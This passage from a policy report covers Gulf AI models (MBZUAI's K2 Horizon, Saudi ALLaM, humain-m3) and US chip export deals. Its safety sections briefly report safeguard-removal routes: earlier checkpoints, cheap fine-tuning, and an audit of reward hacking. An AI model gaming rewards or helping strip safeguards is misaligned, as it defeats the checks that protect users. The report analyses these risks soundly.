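| 0.9B | All | 5 trillion | Watches and other small devices |
| 3.7B | All | 22 trillion | Phones |
| 7B | All | 22 trillion | Phones and laptops |
| 32B | All | 22 trillion | Laptops and local servers |
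| 36B | About 4 billion | 22 trillion | Local servers |
| 375B | 23 billion | 15 trillion | Large servers |

After the general training stages, the team made five copies of the 375B flagship and trained each to specialise in one area, such as web search or scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into a single model and trained that a little further. The team wanted the model to work as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools.

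The flagship's model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, includes scores for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and MiniMax-M3, and for Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5:

| Test (scores in %) | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified (using tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 80.5 |
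| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 16.9 |

These are good results for the flagship's size, particularly with tools, since GLM 5.2 has twice as many parameters. The K2 team acknowledges that the flagship is weaker on expert science. The card compares it with four open-weight models and leaves out the largest ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

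The 32B model did much worse against its rivals. IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-GGUF* compares it with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is smaller and beat it on eight of nine tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the K2 model scored 36.6% and the Alibaba model 79.8%. The K2 model also trailed 22.5% to 48.0% on a test of bank customer service and 30.2% to 44.7% on scientific programming.

The institute's own 7B model also did better than the 32B on four of the five tests that appear on both cards, according to IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*. This is probably because the 32B was unfinished. Its results came from the first of two final training stages, according to its card. The 7B was one of the strongest models in the release, and solved 70.6% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 50.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

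Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. On launch day it gave the flagship 47 points, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported as 30 more than its predecessor. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, gives it 31, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models. The two scores are not comparable because the page marks the index as updated, and the lower score probably reflects harder tests, not a worse model.

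At launch, MBZUAI (2026) said a new method of generating several tokens at once made the models roughly three times faster, but the K2 team later reported a gain of up to 2.2 times in its technical report.

### What full openness adds to the weights

To find out why a model behaves as it does, or to make it again, outsiders need more than its weights. By November 2026 the institute had published the following for K2 Horizon:

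| Material | What outsiders can do with it | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | See when an ability appeared, or restart training from an earlier point | 380 checkpoints |
| Data for the first training stage | Search it for test questions, errors or private information | 21.6 terabytes |
| Data for the later stages | The same, for the stages that shape the model's final behaviour | Only the programs that produce it |
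| Code | Repeat the training or adapt it | 17 collections |
| Training logs | See what went wrong and how the team responded | Logs of 58 runs |

The logs include failures that developers seldom publish. Late in the first stage of the flagship's training, its loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed training from a checkpoint saved shortly before, but the loss kept jumping at nearly the same place. The team got past that point only after going back about 3,500 steps. Over the whole first stage, it had to go back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times.

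Outsiders can also make comparisons that are impossible with most models. The 32B and 36B models were trained on the same text, but the 36B is a mixture-of-experts model with about a seventh as many active parameters. At the end of the first stage, it trailed the 32B by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests. Because the data was the same, the difference in design probably explains most of the gap.

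### How much MBZUAI had published, and when

At launch, MBZUAI announced that every K2 Horizon model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models* (2026), repeated this in its headline. But the flagship's own card said that only the final checkpoint was available and that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". The card for the 36B model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, also said these would be released. Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted the next day that the training data was still missing. The 7B card, by contrast, described its data, code and checkpoints as already public.

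The institute had kept most of its promise by November. The main gap is the data for the later stages, which outsiders have to regenerate with the published programs. Much of that data is synthetic, and an AI model usually produces different text when given the same prompt twice, so outsiders can approximate these stages but not repeat them exactly. K2 Horizon is less open in this respect than K2-V2, for which the institute also released datasets from the later stages.

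The gap affects anyone who wants to copy the method behind Jais 3. The Jais team reused K2 Horizon's later-stage data to preserve the models' abilities, which it could do because it works at the same institute. An outside team would first have to produce its own version of that data, although the Jais team described every part of its starting point as public and concluded that others could repeat the work.

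K2 Horizon's licences are simpler than Falcon's. All the models and most of the datasets are under Apache 2.0, and the main collection of web text is under a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source. These licences cannot settle claims by the people who wrote the original web pages. For K2 Think V2, the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* (2026) listed data, code and weights as available but called the dataset licences "complicated".

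Full openness also gives away more knowledge than releasing weights alone. A Chinese laboratory that downloads K2 Horizon gets tested software for training large models on Nvidia chips and a record of which choices worked. It would still need the chips, and Chinese developers already have strong methods, so the gain may be small.

### Safety testing

MBZUAI announced its fullest launch-day safety results for K2 Think V2. The team measured how often the model responded safely to harmful or risky requests. It scored 98.2% on subjects such as violence, crime and medicine, 97.25% on discrimination and toxic language, and 83% on privacy, personal data and physical safety. The team rated the risk in this last category "Critical" in its table, but in the accompanying text it called the performance satisfactory with room for improvement. The model also refused 89.5% of requests to write code that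 exploits security flaws, a large improvement on the first K2 Think, though about one request in ten still succeeded.

The model card published with the weights of K2 Horizon's flagship model included no safety results. The technical report that followed in November has chapters on safety in conversation and in agent tasks, and an audit of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The institute may have run these tests before the release, but outsiders could not assess the results until the weights had been available for about two months.

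Good results would offer limited reassurance in any case. The Jais team cites research showing that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Full openness makes safeguards even easier to avoid. MBZUAI credited much of K2 Think V2's safe behaviour to the fine-tuning of K2-V2, a late stage of training. When a developer publishes checkpoints from every stage, someone who doesn't want those safeguards can download a checkpoint from before the developer added them.

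## ALLaM and humain-m3: Saudi Arabia's closed and open models

MBZUAI replaced a Chinese base model with one it trained itself, but Saudi Arabia has moved in the opposite direction. A Saudi government agency developed the country's first large models, the ALLaM series, and trained one of them from scratch. On 3 September 2026, the day MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, HUMAIN announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. HUMAIN has promised to publish the weights of humain-m3 but keeps private the weights of the ALLaM model used in its chat application.

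### Two ways of building ALLaM

Researchers at SDAIA, the government agency, built three models from Llama 2, an open-weight series from the American company Meta, because Arabic text is scarce and training from scratch is expensive. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay et al., 2024) describes these models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a fourth, also with 7 billion, that was trained from scratch.

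Adapting Llama 2 took three steps:

1. Extend the vocabulary. Llama 2 often split Arabic words into single letters, so the team worked out a set of Arabic tokens and added the ones that Llama 2 lacked.
2. Choose starting values for the new tokens. The team took the fragments into which Llama 2 would have split each new token and averaged their values. The model learned much faster this way than from random values.
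3. Continue training on a mixture of Arabic and English. The two smaller models went through 1.2 trillion tokens of it, and the largest through 600 billion.

TII later used much the same method to turn Falcon 3 into Falcon Arabic. The main danger in the third step is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones. SDAIA's team limited this by changing the weights only in small steps and keeping plenty of English in the training mixture. In short trials of six mixtures, 45% Arabic and 55% English worked best. The team judged these trials partly by an Arabic test translated from English, which may not reward knowledge of the Arab world.

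The team had 540 billion tokens of Arabic, half from websites, news, books and audio transcripts and half translated from English by an in-house program. TII avoided machine translations for Falcon Arabic, but Bari and colleagues found that translated text made training more stable and helped the model keep its English. Both teams may be right, since translated text can link two languages well and still carry the cultural assumptions of the original language.

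The team trained the from-scratch ALLaM model on 4 trillion tokens of English, then on the same 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English text. In earlier trials with 1-billion-parameter models, starting with both languages sometimes weakened the models' English or slowed their learning of both languages. Because the team started with English alone, only about a tenth of the larger model's training text was Arabic, and half of that was translated. It still did better than the 7-billion-parameter model adapted from Llama 2 on standard knowledge tests in both languages.

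Adapting an existing model took much less computing than training one from scratch. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the computing that went into ALLaM's 70-billion-parameter base model. SDAIA's team had between 128 and 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at most a quarter of the number TII had used for Falcon 180B.

### The version anyone can download

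SDAIA released the from-scratch model as a preview, which is now on Hugging Face under HUMAIN's name. The model card, HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, does not name the licence and refers users to a separate licence file. The preview is open-weight but not fully open. In 2024 the team was still auditing its training data and could not say when, or whether, it would share any.

The card includes average scores on 12 Arabic tests and 14 English ones:

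| Model | Arabic average (%) | English average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B preview | 64.4 | 46.9 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| TII's Falcon3-7B | 41.3 | 58.0 |
| Jais, adapted 70B version | 58.3 | 53.5 |
| Meta's Llama-3.3-70B | 71.4 | 67.7 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 70.1 |

In Arabic, the preview outscored every other model of its size in the comparison, and a Jais model ten times larger. But more than half of its lead over Qwen2.5-7B came from one test, a set of multiple-choice questions from the Saudi Ministry of Education's learning platform. ALLaM scored 91.8% on it and the Qwen model scored 66.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same as ALLaM. ALLaM may be good at the Saudi curriculum, which would be useful in Saudi schools. It may also have trained on text close to the questions.

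The preview was weaker at following instructions. In a test with several instructions per prompt, it followed all of them 31% of the time, while Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model did so 69% of the time. It also accepts only 4,096 tokens at a time, compared with 256,000 for TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic 7B. All the rival models in the table are now old, and in TII's own tests, its newer Arabic model scored higher than ALLaM.

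### Testing ALLaM 34B through a chat window

A larger ALLaM model, with 34 billion parameters, is closed. HUMAIN has run it on its own machines since August 2025, and people use it through the HUMAIN Chat app. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform* reported that the model also powers HUMAIN's Horizon Pro laptop. When HUMAIN Chat launched, Saudi Gazette reported that the Canadian AI company Cohere had ranked ALLaM 34B as the best Arabic model in the region. Cohere later became HUMAIN's partner.

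HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, was modest about the series when Martin (2026) interviewed him for *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*. He said that building an Arabic model from scratch had gone "relatively well" and had taught his team how such models work. He also said that ALLaM had used about 4,000 chips, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands. The 4,000 figure is about four times the maximum that Bari and colleagues gave in 2024, so it probably refers to a later version.

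Outside researchers have tested ALLaM 34B only through HUMAIN Chat, as any customer could. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* put 23 prompts to the chatbot five times each and collected 115 answers. The prompts covered formal Arabic, five regional dialects, switching between languages, factual knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning about time, creative writing, and attempts to get unsafe answers. Three AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored every answer.

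The test has only about two prompts for each dialect or skill, so one unlucky question can change a result considerably. Asking each question five times shows how consistent the answers are but does not widen the range of questions. Using AI judges is easier to defend, because strong models in MBZUAI's dialect test were far better at recognising an appropriate reply than at writing one. Even so, three AI judges can share a mistake that a native speaker would notice.

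The researchers had to work this way because HUMAIN has not released the weights. With the weights, they could have run thousands of standard questions on a fixed version of the model, and anyone could have repeated the test. Someone using a chat application can't tell whether an answer reflects the model or hidden instructions and filters that a company may have added. HUMAIN can also replace the model at any time, which would make the results out of date. The downloadable ALLaM models don't have these problems, and Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the HELM Arabic ranking, included the series among the open-weight models it tested.

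### How MiniMax built humain-m3

HUMAIN announced humain-m3 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. The announcement's title includes the words "developed by MiniMax" (HUMAIN, 2026), and its full text, which GDN Online carried, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2022, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

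humain-m3 is built on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model that MiniMax launched on 1 June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. MiniMax-M3 accepts text, images and video. MiniMax says it has about 428 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active, and can take up to one million tokens of input. humain-m3 has the same size and design, but its developers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of what HUMAIN calls "Arabic-native content". That is about four times as much natural Arabic as SDAIA's team had in 2024. HUMAIN does not say in its announcement where the text came from, or whether some of it is counted more than once.

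Because so few of the parameters are active, the Arabic training took fairly little compute for a model of this size, about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens by the usual rule of thumb. Training SDAIA's 7-billion-parameter model from scratch had taken about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. HUMAIN got a model about 60 times larger for a broadly similar amount of compute because MiniMax had already done the rest of the training.

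It is less clear how much HUMAIN's own staff contributed. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) described a local team adding language data and training resources to the Chinese base model, but HUMAIN credited MiniMax in its announcement with delivering the finished model. If MiniMax did most of the training, HUMAIN bought a good model but gained less of the experience it would need to build the next one.

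HUMAIN compared humain-m3 with other models on seven public Arabic tests and gave each test equal weight. Wallstreetcn reported these averages from the company's figures:

| Model | Developer | Average on seven Arabic tests |
|---|---|---|
| humain-m3 | MiniMax, for HUMAIN | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | about 80.3% |

humain-m3 came first on five of the seven tests. The gain of 9.03 points over MiniMax-M3 is large, and a trillion tokens of Arabic would plausibly produce it. The lead of about two points over the American models is much less secure. HUMAIN reported the results itself, and because the tests are public, some of their questions may have been in the training text. HUMAIN's announcement does not mention a check for overlap, and outsiders would need the training data to make one, as the ETH Zurich researchers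 did for K2 Think.

HUMAIN also reported results only in Arabic. SDAIA's experience with Llama 2 showed that training in a second language can damage a model's other abilities. MiniMax designed M3 mainly for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks, so a buyer would want to know whether humain-m3 still does both as well as M3.

Some press coverage overstated the achievement. In *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*, Dou called humain-m3 the world's first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, but Jais is three years older, and ALLaM is older too. Dou also reported that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 11.3% the next morning but closed only 1.8% higher.

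### The licence and the promised weights

At first, outsiders could use humain-m3 only as a research preview on HUMAIN Node, the company's platform for AI models. HUMAIN said it expected to publish the weights under the MiniMax Community License once safety training was complete, and was aiming for October 2026. By early December, no news outlet had reported their release, though HUMAIN could have posted the weights without an announcement.

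Publishing the weights would let others run humain-m3 without sending data to HUMAIN or MiniMax, but they would need powerful machines. Although only 23 billion parameters are active at a time, all 428 billion normally have to be kept in memory. Even at one byte each, they would fill 428 gigabytes, more than five A100 chips can hold. The weights would therefore be most useful to cloud companies, universities and ministries with their own servers.

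The licence also puts users of a Saudi model under a Chinese company's terms. Unlike K2 Horizon's Apache 2.0, a community licence is usually written by a developer for its own models, so businesses have to check what it says about commercial use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under such a clause, a company that has built a product on humain-m3 could have to negotiate with MiniMax, even if it had previously dealt only with HUMAIN. HUMAIN presumably has its own contract with MiniMax, but the announcement gives no details of it.

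HUMAIN had a good reason to finish safety training before publishing the weights, since it cannot recall them afterwards. But the benefit of waiting is small, because the weights of the base model, MiniMax-M3, have been public since June. Someone who wants the general abilities of humain-m3 without HUMAIN's safeguards can start from the base model. Removing safeguards is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

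This may also explain why HUMAIN is willing to publish humain-m3 but not ALLaM 34B, though HUMAIN has not given this as its reason. Most of what went into humain-m3 is already public, so HUMAIN would mainly be giving away the Arabic training. Publishing ALLaM 34B would give competitors a model that exists nowhere else.

Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reported HUMAIN's November announcement that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. HUMAIN may only be hosting another developer's model, since in July the Chinese newspaper Global Times had used almost the same description for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Alhamawi also reported that HUMAIN would own its "entire stack", meaning all the machines and software behind its services, and would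 build and run it in the kingdom. HUMAIN could do this and still run a model developed abroad.

### HUMAIN's case for interchangeable models

HUMAIN's strategy makes the choice of a Chinese base look reversible. HUMAIN Node is a marketplace for models from several developers, and Amin told Martin to "think of it as a Switzerland for open models". Middle East AI News (2026) explained that the plan treats models as interchangeable layers while the machines, data and security arrangements stay the same, so a company could move to a better model without rebuilding its systems.

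Saudi organisations already use models from several countries. In July 2026 Middle East AI News counted four running, or due to run, on infrastructure in the kingdom: ALLaM, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, a model from Cohere, and China's DeepSeek. Saudi Aramco's digital arm has run DeepSeek in its Dammam data centres since February 2025, for tasks such as predicting equipment failures. A company that the Saudi state controls was therefore using a Chinese model before humain-m3, which was the first to carry a Saudi name.

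HUMAIN has also made agreements with Western developers:

- **Mistral.** The French company Mistral announced a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros. The two companies plan to develop frontier models that work well in Arabic, and will begin with cybersecurity and voice.
- **Cohere.** It agreed in July 2026 to develop Arabic models with HUMAIN. A separate computing partnership of 50 megawatts should be in place by the end of 2027.
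- **Reflection AI.** Amin said this American company is teaching HUMAIN's staff how to improve ALLaM, with the aim of making it a frontier model.
- **Microsoft.** HUMAIN's Arabic models are due to appear on Microsoft's platforms. This would bring them more customers but would not give HUMAIN another base model.

Amin argues for open weights mainly because they secure access. When asked about the United States temporarily cutting off some models, he said that open weights gave him an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". The clearest example is Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. Wallstreetcn reported that an American export-control order made it unavailable a few days after its release in June 2026, and that it returned worldwide only in July. A stored copy of MiniMax-M3 would have kept working during that time.

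He described open-weight models as a short-term strategy, and said that HUMAIN lacked the researchers and computing power to build a frontier model alone. Other governments have reached a similar conclusion. The number of state-backed projects that train an open-weight base model locally more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, according to a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, cited by Wallstreetcn.

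### The case that HUMAIN will depend on China

A stored copy protects HUMAIN against a sudden loss of access, but it will become outdated, and HUMAIN will need a new base model every year or so to keep up. If HUMAIN stays with MiniMax, it will depend on the company continuing to publish its weights and on Beijing continuing to allow this. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

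HUMAIN could switch to another developer, but switching is harder once a customer has adapted a model. The Arabic training is part of humain-m3's weights, and HUMAIN cannot transfer it to a model from Mistral. It would have to train the new model on the Arabic text again, test it and adjust the services that use it. Wallstreetcn presented this as good news for Chinese developers, whose foreign customers would be more likely to stay. The House committees see it as a threat, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

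The comparison of training costs suggests that the effect is real but limited. If HUMAIN owns the Arabic text, it can repeat the training on another base model for a small fraction of what that model cost to develop. If MiniMax supplied the text or keeps the methods to itself, switching would be much harder. Who controls the text and methods is unclear from the announcement, and it matters more to HUMAIN's independence than the first base model's country of origin.

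The House committees also warn that Chinese models can differ in their behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. More Arabic training would not necessarily remove a political slant or a hidden weakness from the base model. MBZUAI can search K2 Horizon's training data when the model gives a strange answer, but HUMAIN would need MiniMax's help to trace one that came from the original training. The committees' warning covers Chinese models in general and is not evidence of a fault in humain-m3.

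Chinese commentators saw the deal as an advance for China. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in Global Times, quoted Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who called it a shift from selling finished products to exporting technical standards. Chen also argued that the Saudi side would get infrastructure it could control and upgrade. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to praise the deal, but Chen's point about exporting standards is close to what the American committees fear.

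### Reaction in Washington

By early December 2026, news coverage had reported no public reaction to humain-m3 from American officials or members of Congress. The House committees' investigation focused on American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese models. The committees compared the models to Huawei telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. The same argument could apply to a Gulf partner, particularly one that hosts American customers and chips.

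HUMAIN has strong reasons to avoid a dispute. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presented the deal as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. A few days later, Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates said in Hancock's *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) that HUMAIN wants to stay "within the American AI ecosystem". Soliman saw its search for outside investors as preparation for an arrangement with Washington like that of G42, which had given up Chinese hardware suppliers to win American trust. HUMAIN has taken a Chinese model while it still needs American licences for its chips. Whether the chip rules restrict using the model in this way is a separate legal question.

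## The chip agreements of 2023 to 2025 and their security conditions

Until 2023 a company in the Gulf could buy Nvidia's best AI chips without a US licence. Over the next two years the United States required licences for these sales, announced and then dropped a quota, and approved large shipments under separate deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In exchange, G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, and the UAE promised to guard the chips and to pay for data centres in the United States. Most of the exact terms are still secret. The published terms cover the chips and their users, and none restricts the release of weights.

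### Licences, and G42's break with China

In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips, which had applied mainly to China, to more than 40 other countries. These included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both in country group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The main purpose of the change, however, was to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The US government made no concessions at this point, but it could now use chip licences as a bargaining tool.

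G42 made the first large concession. Besides giving up Chinese hardware, it announced in late 2023 that it would sell its investments in China and cut ties with Chinese technology firms, as Middle East AI News reported.

In April 2024, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The US government put in no money and made no public promise of chips, but Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that the White House valued the deal for pushing out Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker.

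Microsoft and G42 backed the investment with what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is misleading, because the parties to it are the two companies. The American and Emirati governments helped to shape the agreement, and Microsoft consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could bring a claim under it, but the US government would have to respond by other means, such as refusing licences.

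In a November 2025 account of its spending in the UAE, Microsoft reported that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, about five times as many as TII had used to train Falcon 180B. Because an American company held the licences and had to meet their conditions, the US government did not need to rely on G42 alone.

### The quota that never took effect

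BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have replaced much of the case-by-case bargaining with a worldwide system of three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could get chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a quota.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none.

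The basic quota for a middle-tier country was computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, spread over 2025 to 2027. A government could double this by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company could also qualify for its own allowance of up to about 320,000 H100s if it met security standards that BIS published in the rule.

BIS also wanted most of the world's AI computing power to stay in the United States and allied countries. An American cloud company that used the rule's fast-track approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

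On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule by no longer enforcing it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the text of the July 2026 rule, shows that more than a year later the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the top chips, although BIS was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries. In May 2025 the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in one of those groups. They therefore avoided the quota but still needed licences, and American officials could again attach conditions to each licence without publishing them.

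### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and on 15 May he and the UAE's president unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres covering 10 square miles. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and run it in partnership with American companies, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The National (2025) quoted an estimate by Lennart Heim of the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation, that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 50 times the number in the abandoned quota, and a B200 is considerably more powerful than an H100.

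In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to build or finance data centres in the United States as large as those in Abu Dhabi, according to a White House statement reported by Arab Times. Arab Times also repeated a Reuters report that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a figure that does not appear in the Commerce Department's announcements. At that rate, filling the campus would take about five years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) reported more than $200 billion of commercial deals from the visit, on top of the $1.4 trillion of investment the UAE had already promised.

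The agreement between the two governments is called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The public summary, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long and mentions "a set of joint commitments" to protect critical technologies without listing them. The governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days. Its first interagency meeting was more than ten months later, on 26 March 2026, according to a State Department release that UAE Preferred reprinted.

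Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, launched the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh, announced its own deals. Nvidia was to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. AMD agreed to a joint project of up to $10 billion to install 500 megawatts of computing capacity. These were commercial plans, and HUMAIN could not import the chips without export licences.

### The approvals of November 2025

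Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held off issuing any chip licences after Trump's visit. Microsoft was the first company to get one under the new administration, in September 2025, for GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 A100s.

On 19 November the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and HUMAIN themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says "both companies" were getting approvals for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), a Bloomberg report based on an emailed statement, gives the figure as 35,000 each, as does a longer Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. The most likely total is therefore 70,000. The limit is on computing power,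 so either company could presumably buy a larger number of weaker chips.

A GB300 is at least twice as powerful as an H100 by BIS's performance measure, so each company's approval was larger than the basic three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given its whole country. Both approvals were still small compared with the companies' plans. HUMAIN had announced earlier the same day that it wanted 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), and G42's 35,000 chips would need only a few per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned power.

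Delivery took even longer. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba confirmed the arrival of a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the framework. Two months later, BIS exempted approved Emirati recipients from the licence requirement. In October 2026, HUMAIN and Nvidia announced a plan to install about 27,000 chips in stages, starting by the end of the year.

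### Pax Silica

Qatar and the UAE have also joined Pax Silica, a group of countries that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reported that the UAE signed the group's declaration in Abu Dhabi on 14 January 2026 with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs.

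Saudi Arabia was not a member of Pax Silica. Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* reported that Helberg had held initial talks in Riyadh that week. He said the kingdom already had a substantial AI deal with the United States, but did not say whether Washington would invite it to join. In June, The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) listed the members, and Saudi Arabia was still not among them.

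Membership in Pax Silica requires little of the Gulf states. In the declaration, which the Government of Lithuania has published, the signatories acknowledge the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but lists the complaints against it, including that it is non-binding and unfocused.

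The UAE has used its membership to promote its own way of monitoring chips. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reported that in June 2026 the country proposed a system for members to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. If other countries adopted something similar, G42 would gain from having started early.

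### The conditions by type

The governments and companies have described six types of condition, mostly in general terms.

| Condition | Published | Reported or claimed | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and cyber security | Microsoft and G42 must meet or exceed US standards | Microsoft had to satisfy both kinds of requirement to get chips | The detailed standards and any audit results |
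| Customer screening | The campus is reserved for large US cloud companies and approved providers, with identity checks on customers | G42 tracks every task on its machines | How a provider wins approval, and which customers it must refuse |
| Reporting | G42 and HUMAIN must report, and BIS monitors them | G42 is testing a live view of chip use for US partners | What the reports contain and how often they are due |
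| Exclusion of Chinese suppliers | G42's own pledge | The White House welcomed Huawei's removal | Whether any licence requires it, for G42 or HUMAIN |
| American operation | US companies will operate data centres on the campus | Nvidia and others are partners in the first gigawatt | How G42 and the US companies divide the capacity |
| Matching investment | The UAE will build or finance equally large US data centres | Emirati bodies have already invested heavily | The timetable, and any penalty for falling short |

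Only a few people know what the licences require. Bloomberg's sources would not tell it the specific security conditions for the November approvals. Some secrecy is normal, since American law protects information in licence applications, and detailing a data centre's defences would help an attacker. But BIS published the security standards in the Diffusion Rule, so it could presumably publish at least an outline of the current ones.

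G42's tracking system is the safeguard with the most public detail, and at least part of it is voluntary. The company has a set of compliance procedures called the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 stated in its announcement, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* (AAP), that the Commerce Department had approved these procedures and that they would govern the chips approved in November 2025.

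The additional tracking system, which G42 calls a common operating picture, uses cryptography to record every task on a cluster of chips and to check that only authorised organisations use it, according to the UAE Embassy. Helberg told a committee of the House of Representatives that G42 had taken these steps voluntarily. The State Department wrote in March 2026 that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system, and the embassy calls it a pilot. Outsiders cannot tell how many of G42's chips it covers. If the system is voluntary, G42 could abandon it without breaking a licence, though doing so would probably damage its standing with the US government.

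The announcement of the campus does not make clear whether American companies alone will operate the data centres. Lutnick said in it that American companies would operate them, but the Commerce Department described the campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies". Under Lutnick's version, G42 would be mainly a builder and landlord, while a partnership could give it a share in running the machines and deciding who uses them.

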